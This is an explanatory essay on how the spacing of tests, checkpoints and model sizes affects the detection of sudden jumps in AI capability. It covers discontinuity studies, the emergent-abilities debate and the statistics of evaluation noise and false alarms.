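# How often to measure AI systems in order to detect sudden changes in capability

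## What a jump in capability is and how measurement can miss it

People learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by testing it, and they test it only occasionally. A developer tests a model at some points during training and again before release. Outside researchers often get access later and may need weeks to run their tests and publish the results. If the system's abilities change suddenly between tests, testers will notice it only at the next test, if at all, and by then it may look like ordinary fast progress. How often to measure therefore matters to anyone who sets a testing schedule, monitors a model already in use, or forecasts what the next models will do.

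People disagree about whether AI progress will include sudden changes. Katja Grace and three co-authors examined abrupt change in past technologies in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long study. They were interested because advanced AI that arrived in a large jump would arguably be more likely to come sooner than forecast, surprise people, shift power and be dangerous. It would also change what is worth studying, from when the present trend will reach human level to how to get a warning.

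### Capability, score and date

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, and a score is the result of one test on one occasion. The two usually move together, but computer chess has a well-documented exception. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against one another. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the top rating climbing very regularly from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when it rose by about four extra years' worth of progress at once. Around then, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped at around the same time, but by roughly 120 points less, so part of the rise came from better software and part from the faster computer.

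A similar question came up in April 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. The model's system card, the document that reports its test results, described a "striking leap in scores" over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?*, an essay on the evidence, points out that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. The score therefore rises from 0 to 1 if it counts finished attacks, but from 28 to 32 if it counts steps. The essay concludes that this result does not seem to imply a large jump, although most older scores were not comparable and no trend could be fitted.

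The *test interval* is the gap between two successive measurements, counted in time, training steps or training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). The *reporting lag* is the time from a measurement until the people who must act on it learn the result. The *detection delay* is the time from the change itself until somebody recognises it as a change. This delay is often longer than the wait for the next test, because one surprising score may not convince anybody.

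### One jump on two schedules

A *jump*, or discontinuity, is a rise or fall in capability far larger than the earlier trend would give over the same time or input. An *acceleration* is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, whereas after a pure jump progress continues at the old rate from a new level. A steep but continuous rise can increase capability as much as a jump does, but in many small steps. A noisy measurement can produce a high score even when capability has not changed, because of lucky answers or a fault in the test.

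A sudden jump can look like steady growth when tests are far apart. Suppose a model's score is 40 on 1 January and rises by 1 point a month, except that on 15 June it also jumps by 10 points in a day. Monthly tests would show 45 on 1 June and 56 on 1 July, a gain of 11 points in a month when the trend would have given 1. Yearly tests would show 40 one January and 62 the next, a gain of a little over 1.8 points a month. Without earlier measurements, a yearly tester would have no reason to doubt that this was the normal pace.

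Earlier measurements help the yearly tester less than one might hope. A history of 12-point years would make 22 points look odd, but at least four different histories lead to the same 62:

| What happened | 1 January | 1 July | Next January | January after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 10 points on 15 June | 40 | 56 | 62 | 74 |
| Acceleration to 1.83 points a month from 1 January | 40 | 51 | 62 | 84 |
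| Ten extra points spread evenly over May, June and July | 40 | 53 | 62 | 74 |
| No change, but one January test comes out 10 points too high | 40 | 46 | 62 | 64 |

Someone who tests yearly can't tell the jump from the acceleration or the bad measurement until the score in the last column is available, and the jump and the three-month climb still have identical scores then. A test in July would separate most of the cases, but a test with an error of a few points couldn't reliably distinguish 51 from 53. Monthly tests would distinguish the jump from the three-month climb, because the climb would appear as three gains of about 4.3 points and the jump as a single gain of 11.

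The delays differ just as much. On the monthly schedule, the unusual score arrives 16 days after the jump, and a score of 57 on 1 August, 47 days after the jump, makes a fluke unlikely. On the yearly schedule, the unusual score arrives after 200 days, and the score that rules out an acceleration arrives after 565 days. A one-month reporting lag adds a month to each delay. If the yearly tester announces in the first January that progress has nearly doubled in speed, that is a *false alarm*, a report of a change that did not take place, because the actual change was a single jump.

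A temporary change can begin and end between tests and leave no trace in the results. Suppose a faulty update takes 10 points off the score on 5 March and the developer repairs it on 20 March. The monthly tester records 42 on 1 March and 43 on 1 April, exactly on trend. If a fifteen-day fault is equally likely to begin on any day, a monthly test has about an even chance of falling within it, and a yearly test has about a 4% chance. More careful scoring on the test days would not improve those odds.

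### Sudden along which axis

The discussion so far has measured progress against calendar time, which suits a regulator or a company planning its defences. A developer may care more about training steps during a training run, and a forecaster may care more about compute or successive releases. The same progress can look smooth when plotted against one of these and abrupt when plotted against another.

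Suppose a developer's models gain 5 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If its next model uses a hundred times the compute of the last one, the score rises by 10 points on release day. Users see a jump, but on a chart of score against compute, the new model is exactly on the trend line. Conversely, "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly as models get larger, are sudden with respect to model size, whether or not they appear suddenly over time.

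Plotting capability against releases is awkward because developers choose when to release, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress merely because there are more of them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore uses two versions of the data. One is the usual list of record-setting models. The other draws a straight line from each record to the next and takes a value for every day. The main conclusions held in both versions.

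Whether a jump appears also depends on whose releases are charted. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who claimed that Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all developers. On his reading, Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Whether or not Naam is right about this case, a company catching up with its rivals can produce a jump in its own trend without producing one in the trend across all developers.

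### Measuring a jump in years

To say how big a jump is, one needs a unit that works for chess ratings as well as for bridges. AI Impacts uses time: how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate per year − years since the last value.

In the worked example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the time that passed, it gives no jump when a quantity stalls for years and then catches up with its old trend all at once.

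In the invented series, the monthly tester measures 11 months of progress where 1 was expected, and the yearly tester measures 22 where 12 were expected, so both estimate a jump of 10 months. A long test interval therefore does not by itself distort the size of a jump, provided that the past rate is known and the scores are accurate. But the yearly tester lacks a good reason to trust the estimate, because the past rate is based on so few points and the extra progress could have come at any time in the year.

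Estimating the past rate also requires the most judgement. The researchers chose which period counted as the current trend, usually treated it as linear or exponential, and took the average rate between its first and last points. They kept the old rate after one surprising point, but generally accepted that a faster trend had begun after two in a row. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking every jump for an acceleration, but with yearly measurements it means waiting another year for the next result.

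The size of a jump can depend enormously on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a fixed date. The choice of scale matters too. AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4% of images in the 2012 ImageNet competition, while every other entry mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of the trend using the raw error rate, 4 using its logarithm and 6 using its reciprocal. The raw rate is the least natural of these scales because it treats a drop from 50% to 49% as equal to a drop from 2% to 1%, which is presumably harder.

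### What the study of past technologies found

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years *moderate*, one of at least 100 years *large*, and either kind *substantial*. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend.

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends contained substantial jumps, 88 in total, of which 39 were large. Ten events produced a robust large jump in at least one trend. The most extreme modern example is the first nuclear weapons, which were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

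AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound on the odds for an arbitrary technology, because its researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions and offering a bounty. They also followed some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the rates too low, but this error is smaller.

Even as an upper bound, the rate of large jumps depends on whether one counts them per year or per data point. AI Impacts gives an average of 0.001 robust large jumps per trend per year, but also reports that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For a measure that gets ten new data points a year, as an AI benchmark easily might, the chance of a jump in a given year is about 0.1% based on the yearly figure, but about 13% based on the per-point figure if the points are independent. We cannot tell from the study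 which figure is the better guide to AI.

Data was sparse throughout, so the researchers usually did not test a point for a jump if it had fewer than two predecessors or if they suspected that earlier data was missing. They also did not label a jump "robust" if the trend before it was based on few data points or was irregular. Only 20 of the 88 substantial jumps and 14 of the 39 large ones were robust. The figure of 88 is therefore misleading without the 20, because most of those jumps were departures from trends that were never clear.

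Book production shows why the filter is necessary. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates of European output for every century up to 1500 and every fifty years after that. The formula gives jumps of 161 years in 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550. As the paper notes, when data points are a century apart, a hundred-year jump might not be perceptible from one year to the next. The data do show faster growth after the invention of the printing press, when the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

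Jumps and accelerations often occur together, which makes them harder to separate. In 1987, a new superconductor's operating temperature was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record's yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin at about the same time. Growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but the records show no substantial jump when compared with a single straight line through all of them. Epoch AI found both effects with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks), these models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data, which may be too little to reveal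 one.

The ten-year threshold fits technologies with centuries of records better than it fits AI. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, reached it, and AI Impacts (2015) was last revised in March 2021, well before current models. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of trend. That is far short of a substantial jump by AI Impacts' definitions, but a lead of that size could appear and disappear between two yearly tests.

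## Spacing measurements across training and model size

Developers can test a model during training by saving *checkpoints*, copies of the model after a certain number of steps. They can also train the same kind of model at several scales and test each one. Researchers measure scale in training compute or in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Developers usually have to choose the spacing of checkpoints and model scales before they know where capabilities will change suddenly. If the measurements are too far apart, a gradual rise looks the same as a jump.

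### How close together the points must be

Suppose that a score rises from 20 to 80 at a constant rate over 3,000 training steps. If the developer tests every 4,000 steps, the whole rise can fall between two tests, which would show 20 and 80, as they would if the score had jumped suddenly. Testing every 1,500 steps always catches the score partway up, but perhaps only once, at around 50, and a single intermediate score could be a measurement error. Testing every 1,000 steps gives at least two intermediate scores, such as 40 and 60. A sudden change would produce that pattern only if both scores were wrong by the right amounts.

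If a ramp has width *w* and the tests are a distance *d* apart, neighbouring scores can differ by at most a fraction *d*/*w* of the total rise, whereas a sudden change puts the whole rise between one pair of neighbours. Setting *d* to *w*/3 limits the largest gain on a ramp to a third of the rise and guarantees the two intermediate scores. As a working rule, then, telling a ramp of width *w* from a sudden change takes a spacing of about *w*/3 or less, provided that errors in the scores are small compared with the rise.

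The developer rarely knows the width of a rise in advance, so the rule is often more useful for finding a limit on the width from the spacing of the tests. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring tests, the developer learns only that it was no wider than the gap between them. This is less of a problem within a training run, because the developer can save many checkpoints, test a few, and go back to the ones in between if two results differ by a surprising amount. Filling a gap between two model sizes requires another training run.

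Across model sizes, the width of a rise in capability is measured as a ratio of compute, because developers usually enlarge models by multiples. To show that a rise over a tenfold increase in compute was gradual, models need to be about 2.2 times apart in compute (roughly the cube root of ten). Models ten times apart can reliably show that a rise was gradual only if it took a thousandfold increase. Safety policies that require a new test each time compute grows by a set multiple also space their tests by ratio.

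### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which language models seemed to acquire an ability abruptly as they grew. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On its charts, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above it.

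On an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance, so increasing the size was apparently enough.

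The models in these charts were far apart in training compute. PaLM's jump on Word in Context came between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, about a tenfold difference in compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored at about chance, and the models that scored clearly above chance were trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³, thirty to fifty times as much. A steady rise in accuracy across that gap would have produced the same two results.

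Wei and colleagues also noted that scoring might partly explain emergence. If a long answer counts only when every character matches, small improvements can accumulate without raising the score. They checked six of the emergent tasks using loss, which falls as a model gives the correct text more probability. Loss fell even among small models whose ordinary scores were still close to random. But they considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

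### A ten-token answer

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a general argument. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *L* tokens, the chance that the whole answer is right is about *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

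accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't true, though they found that it reproduced the shape of the published curves. Here is what it gives for a ten-token answer and five models of increasing size:

| Model | Chance that each token is right | Average tokens right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
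|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| B | 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| C | 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| D | 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| E | 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

Someone who tests only A and E, and gives credit only for complete answers, sees an ability go from almost nothing to 60%. Skipping the points between A and E and giving no partial credit are separate mistakes, so correcting one doesn't correct the other.

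Testing B, C and D as well deals with the shortage of points. The largest gain between neighbours is now 25 percentage points out of 59, so the rise no longer looks like a single leap. It still looks as if little happened until C, because the all-or-nothing score hides the early progress. Partial credit reveals that progress, since A already gets six tokens in ten right. But partial credit with only A and E gives 6.0 and 9.5, which fit a sudden change between the models as well as a steady one. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critical essay on language models, describes the two faults acting together when it points out that a few widely spaced points on a curve such as *x*ⁿ look like emergence, while the same points on a straight line don't.

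For some metrics, taking more measurements does not reveal gradual improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes an underlying score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale and a benchmark that reports 1 when that score is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 however many models one tests, and only a different metric would reveal the smooth rise.

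Schaeffer and colleagues add that a small test set can make a weak model look completely incapable. On a 100-question test, model A would score zero more often than not, even though its true success rate is above zero.

The all-or-nothing score is still valid because some tasks require every step to be correct. An attacker who needs ten correct commands in a row gains nothing from getting nine right, and the simulated network attack that Claude Mythos Preview finished has the same structure. The all-or-nothing score measures whether the model can complete such a task, and the partial score gives earlier warning that it is getting close.

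### Testing the two explanations

To test their account, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same outputs in two ways. All-or-nothing accuracy showed the familiar sharp rise on longer answers. Token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even on all-or-nothing accuracy.

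They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported cases came. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Where LaMDA's outputs were available, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. The researchers also created the appearance of emergence in a set of small image-compression networks. The networks improved gradually, but they appeared to gain a new ability when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen threshold.

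This is strong evidence that the metric matters, but weaker evidence about spacing. Only four GPT-3 sizes were available through OpenAI's service, and the largest two had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. A smooth line through four such points can't rule out a sudden change between the two largest models. The paper claims that the emergent abilities reported up to then were likely to be artefacts of the analysis, but it doesn't claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

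Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look discontinuous when it is measured with five models spread over many orders of magnitude. Training enough models to fill the gaps is too expensive for most researchers, so they used 77 public models from 21 families.

Models from different families get different results from the same compute, so the researchers needed a common scale. They reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three summary measures, which together captured about 97% of the variation between models. Within each family, the main measure rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers could then express a model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

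With the gaps filled, four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list followed smooth S-curves: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The scores were still ordinary accuracies, so the smooth curves came from the extra data points. For the two language tasks, curves fitted to 47 weaker models predicted the results of 30 stronger ones well. The researchers published their predictions before newer models came out, and the predictions held up for models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

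One weakness of the study is that its horizontal axis comes from benchmark scores. If a new training method raised every ability at once, the model would move far to the right along the same smooth curve. The study therefore shows that abilities labelled emergent can rise predictably along with more ordinary ones, but it does not rule out that they could all jump together.

### Jumps that better metrics do not remove

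Later work found cases that the choice of metric doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value. That value was the same for accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score. However, knowing where improvement starts isn't enough to determine how gradually performance rises afterwards.

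*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of luck in training, which scaling charts usually leave out. A training run starts from random values set by a number called the seed, and researchers normally train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size and examples up to length 35, then tested them at length 40. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs generalising to the longer sums and others largely failing.

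As the models got larger, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 70% at the third. A developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump at any of the three, or a success followed by a failure. Adding sizes in between would only add more results that depend on chance in the same way. The remedy is to train several models of the same size, which is practical for small models but very expensive for large ones.

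The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error, so the metric wasn't creating them. One change was abrupt for the whole population of runs. Successful runs appeared once models had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts of a model that relate one token to others). These minimums were well below the sizes at which a typical run succeeded, so a chart with one run per size would put the threshold too high.

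Results for actual language models are more limited. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in their last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training 80 copies. When the training data included 10% of MMLU examples, some of the smaller models never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models consistently scored around 25% or higher. Randomising only the top of a trained model takes less compute than training from scratch, but it may not reproduce the variation between full training runs.

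*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. This seems right given the evidence. A claimed jump in capability with model size deserves little confidence if it rests on an all-or-nothing score and widely spaced model sizes, but some jumps still appear under better measurement.

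### Placing checkpoints in a training run

Adding a checkpoint takes much less compute than training a model of a new size. The main decision is whether to space checkpoints evenly or logarithmically. Even spacing puts the same number of training steps between checkpoints, while logarithmic spacing multiplies the step number by a constant each time, for example 1, 2, 4, 8.

In a run of 143,000 steps with a budget of twenty measurements, even spacing puts the measurements about 7,500 steps apart. By the rule above, this can identify a ramp of 22,500 steps or more anywhere in the run, but it gives almost no information about the first few thousand steps, when models often change fastest. Doubling the step number from one measurement to the next puts eleven of the twenty in the first 512 steps, counting the one before training starts. This schedule can identify any later ramp over which the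 step number grows eightfold, such as from 500 to 4,000. But it has no measurements between steps 65,536 and 131,072, so it could miss a ramp lasting tens of thousands of steps near the end.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of models released for this kind of research, with checkpoints at doubling intervals early in training and at even intervals later. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A thousand steps covers about 2.1 billion tokens. Other public model families had far fewer checkpoints at the time. Biderman and colleagues counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, based on the model with the fewest in each family.

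Even with Pythia, researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used seven roughly evenly spaced checkpoints, the first after about 22,000 steps. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 checkpoints spaced roughly logarithmically, with none between steps 50,000 and 100,000.

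Each selection would have been better at detecting changes at a different stage of training. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, the larger Pythia models began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training data. The seven evenly spaced checkpoints would locate that change to within about 20,000 steps, and the 18 logarithmically spaced ones only to within 50,000. The logarithmic set would do better for a change at step 1,000, because the even set has no checkpoints near there. Neither study was looking for these changes, and each selection may have suited its study's own questions.

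Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on more specific data, needs its own measurement schedule. If fine-tuning lasts 800 steps and a developer keeps Pythia's interval of 1,000 steps, they can measure the model only before and after, so they cannot tell whether its behaviour changed gradually or suddenly.

### Sudden changes inside a single run

The best-known abrupt changes during training involve quite basic skills. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that language models get sharply better at learning from material in the prompt when *induction heads* form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022, a model suddenly starts getting new examples right some time after its loss on the training examples has settled. A developer who stops saving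 checkpoints once the training loss goes flat would miss this change.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched for sudden changes in capability in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has begun to repeat. The probability the model gives the correct next token stays very small and then jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because probability is continuous, the jump can't be caused by an all-or-nothing metric.

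The spacing still limits how abrupt a change can be shown to be. After the first few checkpoints, the gap is 1,000 steps, so a climb lasting 900 steps could look the same as an instant switch. The researchers therefore dated each change to the midpoint between the two checkpoints. In a separate experiment with a single-layer model on an artificial task, they compared steps 2,500 and 3,000, which fell on either side of a sudden drop in loss. They found that two attention heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the relevant inputs.

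They also tested whether the attention patterns caused the new abilities. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a change and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that something inside the model changed between the two checkpoints, though not that it changed instantly.

The timing varied a lot. Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at different points depending on the seed, and some of the smallest never did. So a developer who finds a change at step 20,000 in one run can't rely on a single test at step 20,000 to catch it in the next. Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether more sophisticated abilities in larger models behave the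 same way.

Their search method is useful more generally. They tested the middle one of the 154 checkpoints, then the middle one of whichever half contained the change, and so on. This takes at most eight tests to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the change happened. It works only if the model doesn't lose the ability again, which they checked, and only for an ability that somebody has thought to test.

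### What finer spacing cannot settle

To find sudden changes that an average score hides, one has to look at each skill separately, because closer checkpoints do not reveal them. If a benchmark covers 100 skills and a model learns one of them instantly every 1,000 training steps, then testing every 1,000 steps shows the overall score rising in a straight line. Testing every 100 steps would show separate jumps, but each would be only one point, which would be hard to see among ordinary measurement errors.

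*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that breakthroughs are frequent during training but are hidden by the smoothly falling overall loss, which compresses everything into one number. Its method, POLCA, splits changes in the loss into components and groups examples whose loss changes in a similar way. On English text and artificial arithmetic tasks, it found groups that corresponded to recognisable skills. Because POLCA finds the groups itself, a developer doesn't have to guess in advance which skill will change.

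An average can also stay flat while performance on the underlying questions changes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) sorted questions by difficulty and compared models of different sizes. As size increased, performance on easy questions at first rose and then fell, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. These trends initially cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until performance on easy questions began to improve again, and then it rose sharply. Testing more model sizes would have shown the flat stretch in more detail but not its cause.

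A model may also contain the information for a task before its answers show it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the *readout*, the last part of a language model, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. The readout develops during training, like the rest of the model. After 1,000 training steps, a Pythia model with a billion parameters continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers fed the same internal state to the finished model's readout, it gave "are" a higher probability than "is".

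In Pythia, the readout reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, roughly steps 570 to 1,570. Only one saved checkpoint, at step 1,000, falls inside that window, so more closely spaced checkpoints would help to show how gradual the reorganisation is. Even then, the first correct answer would not reliably show when the model learned the grammar. In small models trained for the purpose, He and colleagues made the readout learn faster than usual, and the gap between what the models encoded and what they answered closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

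## Choosing how often to test: delay, noise and false alarms

A developer who finds a surprising difference in capability between two training checkpoints can go back and test the ones in between. Someone who tests a deployed model, or a company's best model at the time, usually can't go back and test what was available on an earlier date, so they have to choose a suitable schedule in advance. Testing more often shortens the time a jump can go unnoticed, but it costs more, and each test is another chance to mistake noise for a change.

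### How long a jump goes unreported

Suppose that tests are *D* days apart and the reporting lag is *L* days. If a jump is equally likely to happen at any moment between two tests, the wait for the next test is somewhere between zero and *D* days, and half of *D* on average. If the test always detects the jump, the report arrives after

*D*/2 + *L* days on average, and *D* + *L* days at worst.

With monthly tests and a two-week reporting lag, a sudden change is reported 29 days after it happens on average, and 44 days at most. Weekly tests would cut the average to 17.5 days. With a six-week lag, the average is 57 days for monthly tests and 45.5 for weekly ones. Shortening that lag to two weeks would bring the average for monthly tests down to 29 days, so faster reporting can save more time than extra tests. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out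 that when an ability keeps changing, any single estimate of it is out of date by the time anyone reports it.

Tests can also miss a jump. If each test has a probability *s* of detecting it, independent of earlier results, the average delay becomes *D*/2 + *D*(1 − *s*)/*s* + *L*. For monthly tests (*D* = 30 days) that detect the jump half the time (*s* = 0.5), with a two-week lag (*L* = 14 days), the average delay is 59 days.

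### How large a jump the test can detect

Every score from a limited set of questions contains some luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so that a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

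√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 3.1 points, because both scores contain chance error. A two-sided 5% test reports a change when the scores differ by more than 1.96 times that standard error, or about 6.1 points, in either direction. When nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With 1,500 questions in each run, a difference of about 3.5 points is enough to report a change.

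A jump exactly as large as the limit is missed about half the time, because chance pushes the measured difference below the limit. For an 80% chance of detection, the jump has to be about 8.7 points with 500 questions, or 5 points with 1,500. Miller recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before running a test.

Suppose a tester can run 1,500 questions a quarter, either all at once or 500 a month. If accuracy jumps by 5 points, comparing one quarterly test with the next has about an 80% chance of detecting it, while comparing two neighbouring monthly tests has only about a 36% chance. But the monthly tester can also pool the three tests before the jump and the three after it, which gives 1,500 questions on each side and the same 80% chance. A 12-point jump would almost certainly show up in the first monthly test after it.

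Monthly testing loses no precision, provided the tester draws fresh questions each time and doesn't pool results from before and after a jump in capability. Its drawbacks are the fixed expense of each run, such as staff time and arranging access to the model, and more false alarms.

Comparing one 500-question score with the average of the previous twelve also lowers the limit, from 6.1 points to about 4.5, because the average contains little chance error. If capability normally rises, the new score should be compared with the trend instead, or ordinary progress will eventually look like a jump.

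Truong and colleagues describe adaptive tests, which need far fewer questions because they choose each one based on the answers so far, as some university entrance exams do. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions, an adaptive test reached 95% reliability with about 31 questions. Across 22 benchmarks, adaptive tests came within 2% of the full result using 1% to 18% of the questions. This makes frequent testing much cheaper, but an error of 2% could still hide a 2-point jump.

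The limits above are too low when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP. If the standard error also tripled on a 500-question test, two runs would have to differ by more than 18 points to suggest a real change.

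*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half its true size, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate will have a rate of about 33%.

### Asking the same questions again

If the tester uses the same 500 questions every time, the luck of the draw affects both runs equally and cancels out. What matters is how many answers flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this to check whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. They adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the model's accuracy hasn't changed, flips in the two directions are equally likely, and the standard error of the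 difference is

√(flip rate/*n*).

If two runs each scored 60% and their results were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 48% of questions, which gives the earlier limit of 6.1 points. Kübler and colleagues put this disagreement at around 10% between a model and its cheaper version. At that rate, the limit for 500 questions falls to about 2.8 points. An exact calculation gives a slightly higher limit of 3.2 points, because if 50 answers flip, at least 33 must flip in the same direction.

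Some answers flip between right and wrong even when nobody has changed the model. Tiny rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on what other requests the system is handling, can change an answer even on settings that should remove all randomness. The tester therefore has to check whether more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right, not just count the flips. In trials, this check flagged damaged models but not models whose changes provably preserved their output. It could detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy, but that takes roughly 30,000 questions when 10% of answers flip.

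Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one benchmark by almost half. That makes sense when testing for lost capability, but a test for sudden gains should keep the questions that every current model fails, because a much more capable model would start to get those right.

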